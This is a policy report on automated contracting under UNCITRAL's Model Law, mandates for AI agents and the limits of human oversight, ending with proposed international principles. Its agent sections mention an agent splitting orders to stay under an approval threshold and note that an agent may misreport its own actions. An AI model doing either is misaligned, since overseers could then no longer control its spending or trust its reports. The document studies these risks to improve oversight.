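The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws that states can copy into their own legislation. It adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and on 4 December the General Assembly recommended that all states consider it favourably. The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) records that no state asked for a vote.

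The law covers software that forms or performs contracts, whether or not its output is predictable. UNCITRAL (2025) reports that companies were using such software mainly for routine, low-risk transactions, and it expects them to use it for more complex negotiations as well.

Article 5, which resembles the European Law Institute's principle 2, bars courts from denying a contract validity "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in forming it. Article 10 adds that a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking the law merely because it used an automated system.

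Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, for instance by accepting a trading platform's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the article attributes the action to the person who uses the system to perform it. UNCITRAL looks for the person with the strongest link to the action, which may depend on who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Operating the system is not the test, because the operator may be a platform that merely provides the software.

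UNCITRAL regards automated systems as tools without a will of their own, and it avoids the word "decision" so as not to imply otherwise. It also separates attribution from liability, so a court that has attributed an automated order to a person must still apply other law to determine that person's liability.

### An order for 10,000 units

Suppose a small manufacturer buys about 100 pumps a month at 50 euros each. One month its purchasing software mistakenly orders 100 boxes of 100 pumps instead of 100 single pumps. The order comes to 500,000 euros instead of 5,000, and the supplier's software accepts it within a second.

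Under the Model Law, the manufacturer cannot escape the contract on the grounds that nobody read the order or that the quantity was unexpected. It may have a defence under Article 8, which prevents the supplier from relying on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it. States can leave Article 8 out, and the parties can replace it with their own agreement.

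The result therefore depends on the history between the two companies. If the supplier had filled the manufacturer's order for about 100 pumps every month for two years, it should have noticed one a hundred times larger. Article 8 would not help the manufacturer if the supplier had never dealt with it before and often sold 10,000 pumps at a time, because the supplier would have had no reason to be suspicious. The manufacturer would probably also lose this defence if the software's developer had warned it about the confusion between pumps and boxes.

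Nobody at the supplier saw the order, which makes it harder to establish what the supplier knew. UNCITRAL considered a rule on a party's state of mind when only its software acts, but left the question to judges. Article 8 makes their task easier by letting them ask what a reasonable person in the supplier's position would have known.

That can change the outcome, as a Singapore case suggests. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led to trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed them, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited, sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. The majority considered what the programmer of B2C2's software had known. He had not written it to exploit anyone's mistake. A court applying Article 8 could instead ask whether a reasonable trader would have recognised such a price as unintended.

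A successful defence under Article 8 does not turn the order into one for 100 pumps. The country's ordinary contract law determines whether the supplier may deliver and charge for 100. In a state that leaves Article 8 out, the manufacturer would have to rely on the general contract rules about mistakes. The manufacturer also keeps any claim it has against the developer of its software.

### Adoption so far

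UNCITRAL's status overview of 1 September 2026 has no column for the Model Law, so it does not show whether any state has enacted it (UNCITRAL, 2026). Adoption can take years. More than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce by 2024, but the overview marks none as having enacted its 2022 model law on digital identity.

A regional template may speed up adoption. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes it as meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including this one. Companies can also set their own rules on attribution and errors in their contracts, without waiting for a legislature. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms for this purpose, but in May 2026 they were still a working draft that the institute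 had not approved.

### AI agents and their mandates

A single order is fairly easy to attribute, but an AI agent may compare suppliers, negotiate, order, pay, and pass part of the work to another company's agent. Article 7 can still apply because it does not require the user to know about each step. However, the article does not help a company decide what to let the agent do.

Two documents from early 2026 deal with the agent's mandate, meaning its task and the limits on its powers. In January, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes a design for delegation between people and agents and among agents.

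Singapore advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data its task requires. The manufacturer's agent might read stock levels and order from three approved suppliers but have no access to payroll. Tomašev and colleagues apply the same idea to chains of agents. If the purchasing agent hires another agent to compare prices, it should pass on permission to read catalogues but not to place orders.

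The Singapore framework also recommends that a person approve certain steps, especially irreversible or high-stakes ones such as payments. A threshold for each step can fail when an agent takes many small steps. Suppose a person has to approve any order above 5,000 euros. An agent that places 100 orders of 100 pumps, at exactly 5,000 euros per order, buys 10,000 pumps without anyone's approval. The manufacturer also needs a limit on total spending, such as 10,000 euros a month.

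To revoke a mandate, an organisation needs a way to take the agent offline, and Singapore recommends preparing one in advance. Tomašev and colleagues propose that permissions lapse automatically along the whole chain if monitoring detects suspicious behaviour. Neither measure cancels orders the agent has already placed. Under the Model Law, those orders are still attributed to the manufacturer, which could probably rely on its internal limits against a supplier only if the supplier knew or should have known about them.

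Singapore holds people and organisations responsible, and wants them to divide that responsibility in advance among those who build, deploy and use the agent. Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to vouch for the work of any agent it delegates to, so that the company at the top can follow the chain without inspecting every step. At set points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. An agent has no money and cannot be sued, so a particular company would have to accept that liability.

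### Who pays and who should decide

Making operators answer for their systems discourages some bad delegation. A company that has to pay for 10,000 pumps is less likely to let software order them unchecked. The incentive is weaker if the harm is hard to prove or the people harmed are unlikely to sue. Australia's government compensated the victims of Robodebt, but only after years of wrongful demands. In case (c), no payment could make up for wrongly separating a child from her parents, and the officials who chose the software would not be the ones paying.

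The institute's principles and the Model Law leave prohibitions on automation to other laws. Under principle 1, if the law entitled parents to a hearing, a family court could not use software that was unable to consider their evidence. If the software could weigh that evidence properly, the principle would allow its use unless another law required a judge. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell accepts that legislators may find fully automated dispute resolution unacceptable, but she leaves the choice to them. UNCITRAL similarly lets any law that prohibits automation prevail over the Model Law, which contains no duty of human oversight.

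Leaving this to other laws is reasonable in commerce, because the manufacturer chose its supplier and its software, and money can make up for most of the damage if either fails. A resident in case (d) chose neither the grid company's software nor her district's ranking. Attribution only establishes who is to blame after the power fails, so she needs a rule, already in place by then, on who may set that ranking.

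The texts on agents come a little closer to such a rule. Singapore wants organisations to consider whether a task suits an agent, given how serious and reversible its mistakes could be. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each part. By that standard, deciding to remove a child from her home would be hard to delegate, because nobody can establish afterwards how she would have fared there. But a decision can be easy to verify and still belong with a person. On Susienka's argument, a judge should take responsibility for imposing a prison sentence even if software reads it from a fixed table and anyone could check it.

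## Does human oversight do what the principles expect of it?

Most laws and principles on automated decisions deal with difficult cases by involving a person. UNESCO calls for a person to make the final decision when it may involve life and death, California calls for someone to corroborate certain dismissals, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make human oversight of high-risk systems possible. These texts seldom explain what the person should achieve, but the arguments for human decisions suggest four tasks: catching the system's errors, noticing cases that do not fit the rule, taking responsibility for the outcome and treating the affected person with respect. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links oversight to the similar aims of bias correction, accountability and empathy.

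A human reviewer needs evidence beyond the system's output to catch its errors. Her other three tasks require, in turn, the legal power to depart from the usual policy, a real chance to change the result, and time to listen. Researchers have studied how reviewers catch errors far more than how they do the other three tasks.

### The Global Privacy Assembly's resolution

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) sets out what a person needs to do more than approve whatever the system proposes. The Assembly has over 140 member authorities from more than 90 countries, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025). Canada's privacy commissioner submitted the resolution with 13 co-sponsors, and members adopted it in September 2025.

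Only the US Federal Trade Commission abstained. It belonged to the working group behind the draft, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), but the resolution gives no reason for the abstention. The resolution is not binding, but many of the members enforce data protection law and may draw on the resolution when they decide whether a person was involved enough in a decision for the decision to fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR or a similar rule.

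The Assembly distinguishes human oversight, which takes place throughout a decision process, from human review, the part of oversight that re-examines a decision afterwards and lets the affected person give their side. A benefit agency that hears appeals provides review, but it may have nobody checking whether its fraud score selects too many people from one district.

The Assembly lists six considerations that affect whether oversight is meaningful. The overseer must have "agency", meaning effective control that she can use without fear of repercussions. Her role must be clear, since assessing a finished decision is a different job from weighing a score as one input among many. She needs expertise in the subject and in the system's weaknesses. She should have enough time, a reasonable workload and, where appropriate, a chance to question the affected person. She must be able to intervene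 before the decision causes harm, which the ILO's review of dismissals after the event would probably not allow. The organisation should evaluate her on how diligently she worked rather than on the outcome, and it remains accountable for the decision.

The Assembly also suggests "secret shopping", in which an organisation gives overseers decisions it knows to be wrong and checks whether they notice. This may be its most useful proposal, because most texts only assume that overseers notice errors. An overseer who rejected every decision would pass the test, so the organisation would also have to include correct decisions and count how many the overseer overturned.

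Some errors are also hard to plant. In case (c), a child protection service could put a false date in a report, but it could not easily plant a wrong judgment about whether a child would be safer elsewhere, because experts may disagree about which judgment is right.

The Assembly also recommends that overseers document their decisions, particularly when they reject the system's output. These records can reveal a pattern of mistakes, but if only rejections require paperwork, a busy overseer has a reason to accept the output.

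The Assembly accepts that nobody can monitor every decision when a system makes too many too quickly, as in the power cuts of case (d), and suggests checking samples instead. It also concedes that human oversight "will not be an adequate remedy" for a fundamentally flawed or misapplied system. Organisations must first determine whether AI is appropriate in the context, but the resolution gives no test for this.

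### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead an investigator to miss a fraudulent claim because the software did not flag it, or to pursue an honest claimant because the software flagged him, despite evidence in the file that clears him. The bias can also affect drivers. In a test at Volvo, almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

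In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy texts, including manuals and court cases on two controversial American risk tools. Twenty of the texts restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that any of the three approaches calls for.

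Some of his evidence comes from police work. Officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

American judges often depart from risk scores, but usually for the worse. In several places they overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised the number in detention, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

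A score can also affect how people weigh a case even when they decide it themselves. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, when they saw a risk assessment. This matters for the second task, noticing exceptions. In case (c), a judge who sees a risk score might pay less attention to a grandmother's offer to move in, even if she never consciously defers to the score.

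Green's article surveys other people's studies and does not combine their results into one estimate. It includes a counterexample close to case (c). In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff who used a screening score overrode many of its errors, perhaps because they also had the details of the allegation.

### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would pay back. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. A "generic" model took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair"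 one did not.

In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair model and a third from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both models equally often, so the warning did not make them more wary of the discriminatory one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model turned it into a bias against women. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

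Gaudeul and colleagues do not describe this as automation bias, because the professionals ignored much of the advice. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly better, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model. So the professionals relied too little on good advice, while bad advice still influenced them. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which gives some reason to doubt that an overseer will protect an applicant against the overseer's own employer.

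The participants had only a few euros at stake and knew six facts about each applicant, so a recruiter who meets candidates might do better. The models were random forests, which combine many simple decision trees. Random forests are much older than chatbots but suit tables of personal records, so the result is still relevant to a fraud score like the one in case (b). Basing a policy on this experiment alone would be risky, though. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study hiring, write that empirical comparisons of how fairly people, AI and the two together decide "remain scarce".

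### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = -0.23). Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In more than 95 percent of the cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output, which is roughly what oversight rules require.

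The result of combining people and AI depended heavily on which was better at the task. When sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

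In experiments where the system outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the system's own (g = -0.54). This weakens the case for oversight as a general remedy, since organisations often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff. But if the law forbids full automation, the realistic alternative is a person deciding alone, and a person working with the system usually does better than that.

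Even a careful reviewer can increase the number of errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer agrees with the system in almost 97 percent of cases. She corrects 15 of the 50 errors (30 percent), but she also overturns 19 of the 950 correct decisions (2 percent). The office ends up with 54 errors, four more than if it had left the system's decisions alone.

She would have been useful with a worse system. If it got 200 decisions wrong, she would correct 60 of them and make 16 correct decisions wrong, leaving 156 errors. At these rates, she reduces errors only if the system gets more than 6.25 percent of its decisions wrong. A reviewer who was worth having when the office bought its software may do more harm than good after an update makes it more accurate, even though she works exactly as before. The balance also shifts if one kind of error does more harm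 than the other.

Most systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover only generative AI, drawing on 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. They found a similar pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = -0.35, 95 percent confidence interval -0.52 to -0.18). The second figure is based on the 171 effects for which researchers had also tested the AI alone.

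AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also measured outcomes as different as speed, accuracy and creative quality, so the average cannot predict what will happen in a particular office. Because peer review takes time, few of the papers can have tested the newest models. Still, the finding has held through one large change in technology. If newer systems outperform people on more tasks, the gap between a person and system together and the system alone may well grow.

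### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reports a large difference between these two conditions (Cohen's h = 0.81).

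Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment with 359 people in which participants followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time. They could evidently sometimes tell correct advice from wrong, but not often enough to act as a safeguard.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026) used a model that was nearly always wrong on the chosen questions. Without AI, participants answered 27 percent correctly and admitted ignorance 44 percent of the time. With AI, those figures fell to 9 and 3 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. An official who has a ready answer from AI may likewise not notice that she lacks evidence, and so may not ask for more.

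Both studies had to make the AI wrong far more often than a current model would be on similar questions, so they do not show how much relying on such a model harms people. On Shaw and Nave's figures, access to the chatbot would improve average accuracy if it were right more than about three times in eight. According to the July study, nobody has tested whether people's willingness to admit ignorance falls as much when the advice is usually correct. The participants were ordinary people solving puzzles rather than officials with a duty to check. But the studies do measure what an overseer does when the system fails, which is when the law most depends on oversight.

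### Overseeing AI agents

An agent that takes hundreds of steps gives its overseer more to check and less time to check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. At the manufacturer whose purchasing agent needs permission for large orders, a manager who has approved 200 correct orders for pumps may not read the 201st closely enough to notice that it is for boxes of 100.

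Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing automated systems erodes the skills that oversight requires. They build on an observation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. They report that experienced programmers take shortcuts when supervising coding agents, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. An agent may also give a misleading account of its own actions, so reading its explanation cannot replace checking the result.

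Their work is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older forms of automation or from users' own reports. Long-term loss of skill is also hard to demonstrate in an hour-long experiment. The argument about workload is stronger, since it follows from how many steps agents take and how quickly.

### Conditions under which oversight helped

Defenders of oversight can reply that these studies mostly tested a poor arrangement, in which one person accepts or rejects a finished recommendation. There is some evidence that other arrangements work better.

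One approach is to divide the work between people and AI. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when each handled different parts of a task, whether measured against people alone or against whichever of the two did better alone. Their 2024 analysis could not establish this, because only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance. The newer finding is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding fits the Finnish rule that lets an official assess the part of a case that needs judgment and leaves the calculation to software.

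An office could also have the reviewer check only the decisions the system marks as uncertain. Suppose the system in the example can identify 100 uncertain decisions that contain 30 of its 50 errors. If the same reviewer sees only those, she corrects nine errors and wrongly changes one or two correct decisions, which reduces the total number of errors to about 42. The Global Privacy Assembly similarly suggests flagging decisions above a certain degree of risk for mandatory intervention. This approach works only if the system can identify its doubtful cases, and Robodebt's software treated an average income as a fact instead of marking it as uncertain.

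Another approach is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Green reports that people can do better this way. But it takes away much of the time the system was supposed to save, so it suits a few serious decisions better than thousands of small ones.

Incentives and feedback also helped. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. That is a large improvement, but they still accepted most of the wrong advice. Officials seldom get such feedback. A caseworker who refuses a benefit, for example, may never learn that the applicant was entitled to it.

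The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, while the 2024 analysis found no significant effect on whether people and AI together beat the better of the two alone. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Aviation takes training further than most fields, and airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to keep up their skills. An agency could likewise have its officials decide some cases without the software, although few agencies that buy software to save staff time will want to do so.

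This evidence supports particular arrangements of oversight that have been tested, but gives little support to a law that merely requires a person to be present. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, draws the same conclusion and adds that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show it fails to prevent harm.

Accuracy tests cannot show whether an overseer performs the tasks of responsibility and respect. By Susienka's argument, a judge should make up her own mind about a life sentence even if the software is more accurate. The reviewer who raised the number of errors from 50 to 54 might therefore still be worth having in a criminal court, but only if she does not surrender her judgment in the way Shaw and Nave describe.

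### The moral crumple zone

The "moral crumple zone" that Yeung warned of comes from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who in 2019 compared the person working with a complex automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An official who has to clear 300 alerts in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If an alert she approved leads to a false accusation, the file will show her approval, but probably not that 96 seconds was too short for anyone to investigate it properly.

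Green reports that after the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the three companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and he and the companies had chosen to put it into use. The officers could have investigated further before making an arrest, but punishing them left the decision to use such a system unexamined.

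An organisation can also defend a system by pointing to its human overseer before anything goes wrong. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm used to help decide what support job seekers would get. When critics objected, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on human discretion in a similar way when it allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores in sentencing. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because courts have no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if the score may change one, the court should have examined whether it was good enough. Colombia's Constitutional Court used much the same reasoning about the judge who consulted ChatGPT, so the same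 objection applies.

If the operator is responsible for its system's output, the affected person has someone to sue, but an employer can still discipline the official who approved that output. The Global Privacy Assembly's advice to evaluate overseers on their diligence would protect the official better, provided the employer also gave her enough time to be diligent.

Green would move the main responsibility to the people who choose the system. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. If the evidence was insufficient, the agency could not use the algorithm with an overseer as the safeguard. It would also have to publish the justification and obtain approval through a democratic review. In case (b), before the score could affect anyone's benefit, the agency would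 need to test its investigators with real and planted cases and publish how many wrong selections they caught and how many correct ones they dropped.

This would take longer than appointing an overseer, and a legislature or review board could approve a bad system as easily as a court in Wisconsin did. It also does not cover private companies, although an employer or a bank could run the same tests. Its advantage is that the people who must produce the evidence can still decide against the system, whereas an investigator with 300 alerts to review can only reject them one at a time.

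## What could a set of international principles contain?

Reviewers catch only some of a system's errors, so general principles also have to cover the choice of whether to use the system at all. The following list is original to this report and combines tests from existing laws and texts with research on which tasks suit a machine. No state or international organisation has adopted it as a set.

1. An operator may delegate only decisions that it has the power to make and to delegate.
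2. The operator discloses what it delegates, and an accountable body approves the delegation in advance if people cannot avoid the operator's power.
3. A system may decide a question only if it has the evidence the answer depends on, and if either a determinate rule gives the answer or someone can check the outcomes.
4. The conditions become stricter as mistakes become more serious and harder to reverse.
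5. The law lists the decisions that a human being must make however well a machine performs.
6. Before using a system, the operator shows that it does at least as well as the human alternative, on the people it will affect.
7. An affected person can learn the reasons for a decision and put objections to someone with the power to change it.
8. A named person or body answers for every decision.
9. The operator keeps the staff, knowledge and legal power to take the decision back.
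10. The operator and an outside body judge the system's effects across all its decisions.
11. Each delegation ends on a fixed date unless the body that approved it renews it.

The list applies to companies as well as public bodies, and to rule-based as well as learned systems. For its purposes, a score counts as a decision if people nearly always follow it, as in the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling.

### Who may delegate, and who answers

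Applying the first principle means finding the rule that gives the operator its power and checking whether that rule lets anyone else use the power. The English courts did this for the dock workers' board. Few statutes mention software, so a lawyer can read their silence as permission or as prohibition. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts legislation, treats this silence as prohibition. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells agencies that they need express legislative authority before a system itself makes an administrative decision. An international text could also ask for express authority, but accept a general provision like Sweden's.

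The second principle is that a person should be able to find out, before a system decides her case, that it will do so and who approved it. This draws on Stone and Mittelstadt's argument for democratic authorisation and on advice from Australia's information regulator, the OAIC. The regulator's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* recommends that agencies publish the statute that lets them automate and a list of the decisions they automate.

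It is harder to say which private delegations need approval. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) identify four features that increase the need for justification: the decision-maker is public, people have little choice about dealing with it, the consequences are severe, or the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A travel agency that predicts who would like to see holiday offers has none of these features. The grid company in case (d) may be private, but it has the other three, since residents cannot switch to another grid and a power cut is a burden that can cause deaths.

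The eighth principle is to name who answers for the system, which is simple to test by checking whether someone was named before the system started. It is based on the European Law Institute's rule on attribution. The Australian drafters go further and require agencies to nominate someone by position, usually a minister or agency head, whom the law then treats as having made the decision. But a minister who is legally treated as having made 400,000 decisions has not considered any of them individually. Naming her lets people know whom to hold responsible for the delegation, but it does not provide the individual attention that some of the arguments for human decisions require.

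### Which questions suit a machine?

The third principle offers two routes to delegation, and the older one is through a determinate rule. In 2004 Australia's Administrative Review Council concluded that systems that make decisions, rather than help someone make them, generally suit only the parts of a decision that involve no discretion. The 2019 edition of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* reports this view but leaves open that an agency might automate a discretion if it uses that discretion only in a person's favour, or if the person receives notice, can make submissions and can ask for a human decision.

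Official Australian advice has since become less firm. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025) still warned that automation generally becomes riskier the more human cognition a decision requires. The March 2026 version omits that sentence. It says that decisions involving judgement raise different issues from those based on objective criteria, and tells agencies to consult the Attorney-General's Department before they automate judgement. According to a summary of Barlow's article *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions*, a bill to reform disability insurance would explicitly allow software to exercise discretion. If the summary is accurate, Australia may soon cross the line it drew in 2004.

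The other route requires only outcomes that someone can check, not a rule. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) revisits the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 argument that statistical rules predict human behaviour at least as well as experts do. Meehl's claim holds when the question has a short list of possible answers, the expert and the rule receive the same machine-readable data, and they are judged only on their average results.

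The evidence for mechanical rules under these conditions is strong. In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 predictions, mechanical rules beat experts by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of cases. The two were roughly equal in 48 percent, and experts were clearly better in less than 6 percent.

A simplified version of Recht's proof shows why. Suppose 100 claimants have identical records and 20 of them have committed fraud. A forecaster who sees only the records has to give them all the same probability of fraud, *p*. Her penalty for each claimant is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, counted as 1 for fraud and 0 for honesty. Her average penalty is then 0.2(1 − *p*)² + 0.8*p*², which is lowest when *p* is 0.2, the rate of fraud in the group. If the future resembles the past, nobody can do better on average than someone who counts past cases.

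An expert can still do better by knowing something that is not in the record. In Meehl's example, a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl proposed counting how often experts are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception. That is fair, but the test must let the experts meet the person and ask questions, because giving them only the computer's data removes their main advantage. That advantage may shrink, since, as Recht notes, language models can now process detailed health records that earlier systems could not read.

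An accurate prediction may not be enough either. Wang and colleagues studied eight prominent systems that learn to predict a person's future and base a decision on the prediction. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in every one. Two of the flaws bear directly on suitability. First, the system may predict a stand-in for what the operator cares about. An American health program, for example, used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed, which understated the needs of people with poor access to doctors because less was spent on them. Second, a correct prediction may not show what to do. If a defendant is likely to miss his court date, the court still has to find out whether it would be better to detain him or help him get there.

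*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) is about this gap between predicting and acting. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, turn similar concerns into questions that an organisation can answer before it builds a tool, including whether the predictive task is legitimate.

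In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called such systems presumptively illegitimate, meaning developers would have to prove otherwise. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they say instead that the systems fail on their own terms. Both claims require a comparison with human decision-makers, who also find social outcomes hard to predict and treat groups unequally. Finding these flaws in software does not establish that people would do better.

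In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked people how much of each of 100 tasks they wanted AI to do, on a scale from 1 (a person alone) to 4 (AI alone), and collected about ten answers per task. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any task. Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending scored 1.8, jury duty 1.4, and scheduling a business meeting 3.

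Respondents were more willing to delegate a task the more they trusted the machine's ability (a correlation of 0.59 when they imagined an expert doing the task). Their willingness had no statistically significant link to how much harm a failure would cause. This is only weak evidence against laws like Canada's, which depend on harm, because the respondents were American online workers who often disagreed with one another and answered before modern chatbots existed. Such surveys could help a legislature understand which decisions people want to keep, but they cannot establish what a machine does well.

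The third principle is difficult to apply mainly because a question can seem to have a definite answer when the facts behind it are unsettled. The principle mentions evidence first because Robodebt applied a clear formula to the wrong evidence.

### Stakes, reserved decisions and proof

The fourth principle is to consider what would happen to a person if the system were wrong, and how soon someone could restore her position. It follows Canada's levels of harm and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), under which agencies should plan in advance how they will fix errors in decisions that could do significant harm. But whether a mistake can be reversed depends partly on the victim's savings and on whether the operator keeps paying her while it looks into a dispute.

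A decision belongs on the list of those reserved for people if the reason for having a person make it would still hold even if a machine were proven to make fewer mistakes. Italy's law on judges and the EU's rule on suspending platform workers are models, although the reason for the EU rule may not pass this test. The strongest candidates are convicting and sentencing people for crimes, removing a child from their family, choosing a person as a military target and using nuclear weapons. States will disagree about other entries. People might end up only signing off on a machine's decisions, so the list should require them to weigh the evidence as well as make the final decision.

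The sixth principle, on proof of performance, follows the Council of Europe's advice to test systems against other options. Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute for a local test. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of one American pretrial score used data from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted the score, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so the courts there detained too many people. The health technology company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but a later study found a score of 0.63.

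An automated system should be compared with simple alternatives as well as with the existing staff. Wang and colleagues cite research in which formulas that can be worked out by hand were about as accurate as learned models on a range of tasks. Such formulas are also much easier to explain. This principle is hard to apply because some outcomes are never observed. For example, a court learns whether the defendants it released committed crimes, but not whether those it detained would have.

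### Once the system is in use

To satisfy the seventh principle, an operator has to let a person find out which fact counted against her and reach someone who can correct the result. The CJEU's judgment on Dun & Bradstreet already requires an explanation. Wang and colleagues argue that explaining a complex model and reviewing appeals properly uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save. An operator has to include the cost of appeals when it works out whether it can afford a system. None of the eight examples Wang and colleagues discuss seemed to offer satisfactory ways to contest a decision.

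The ninth principle, that people can take the decision back, extends the OECD's call for a way to override a system. An operator meets this principle if it could decide next month's cases without the software. The New Daily (2026), in an opinion piece about automated assessments in Australia, claims that a reviewer can only order a new assessment, after which the system decides again. If so, no official can take back even a single case. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposes a mandatory framework (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). It would include human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The government has asked its Attorney-General to develop a framework of its own (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*).

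The legal power to override an automated system is of little use unless people still know how to make the decisions themselves. Maintaining their skills costs money every year, perhaps for an emergency that never comes, so this principle is probably the easiest to neglect.

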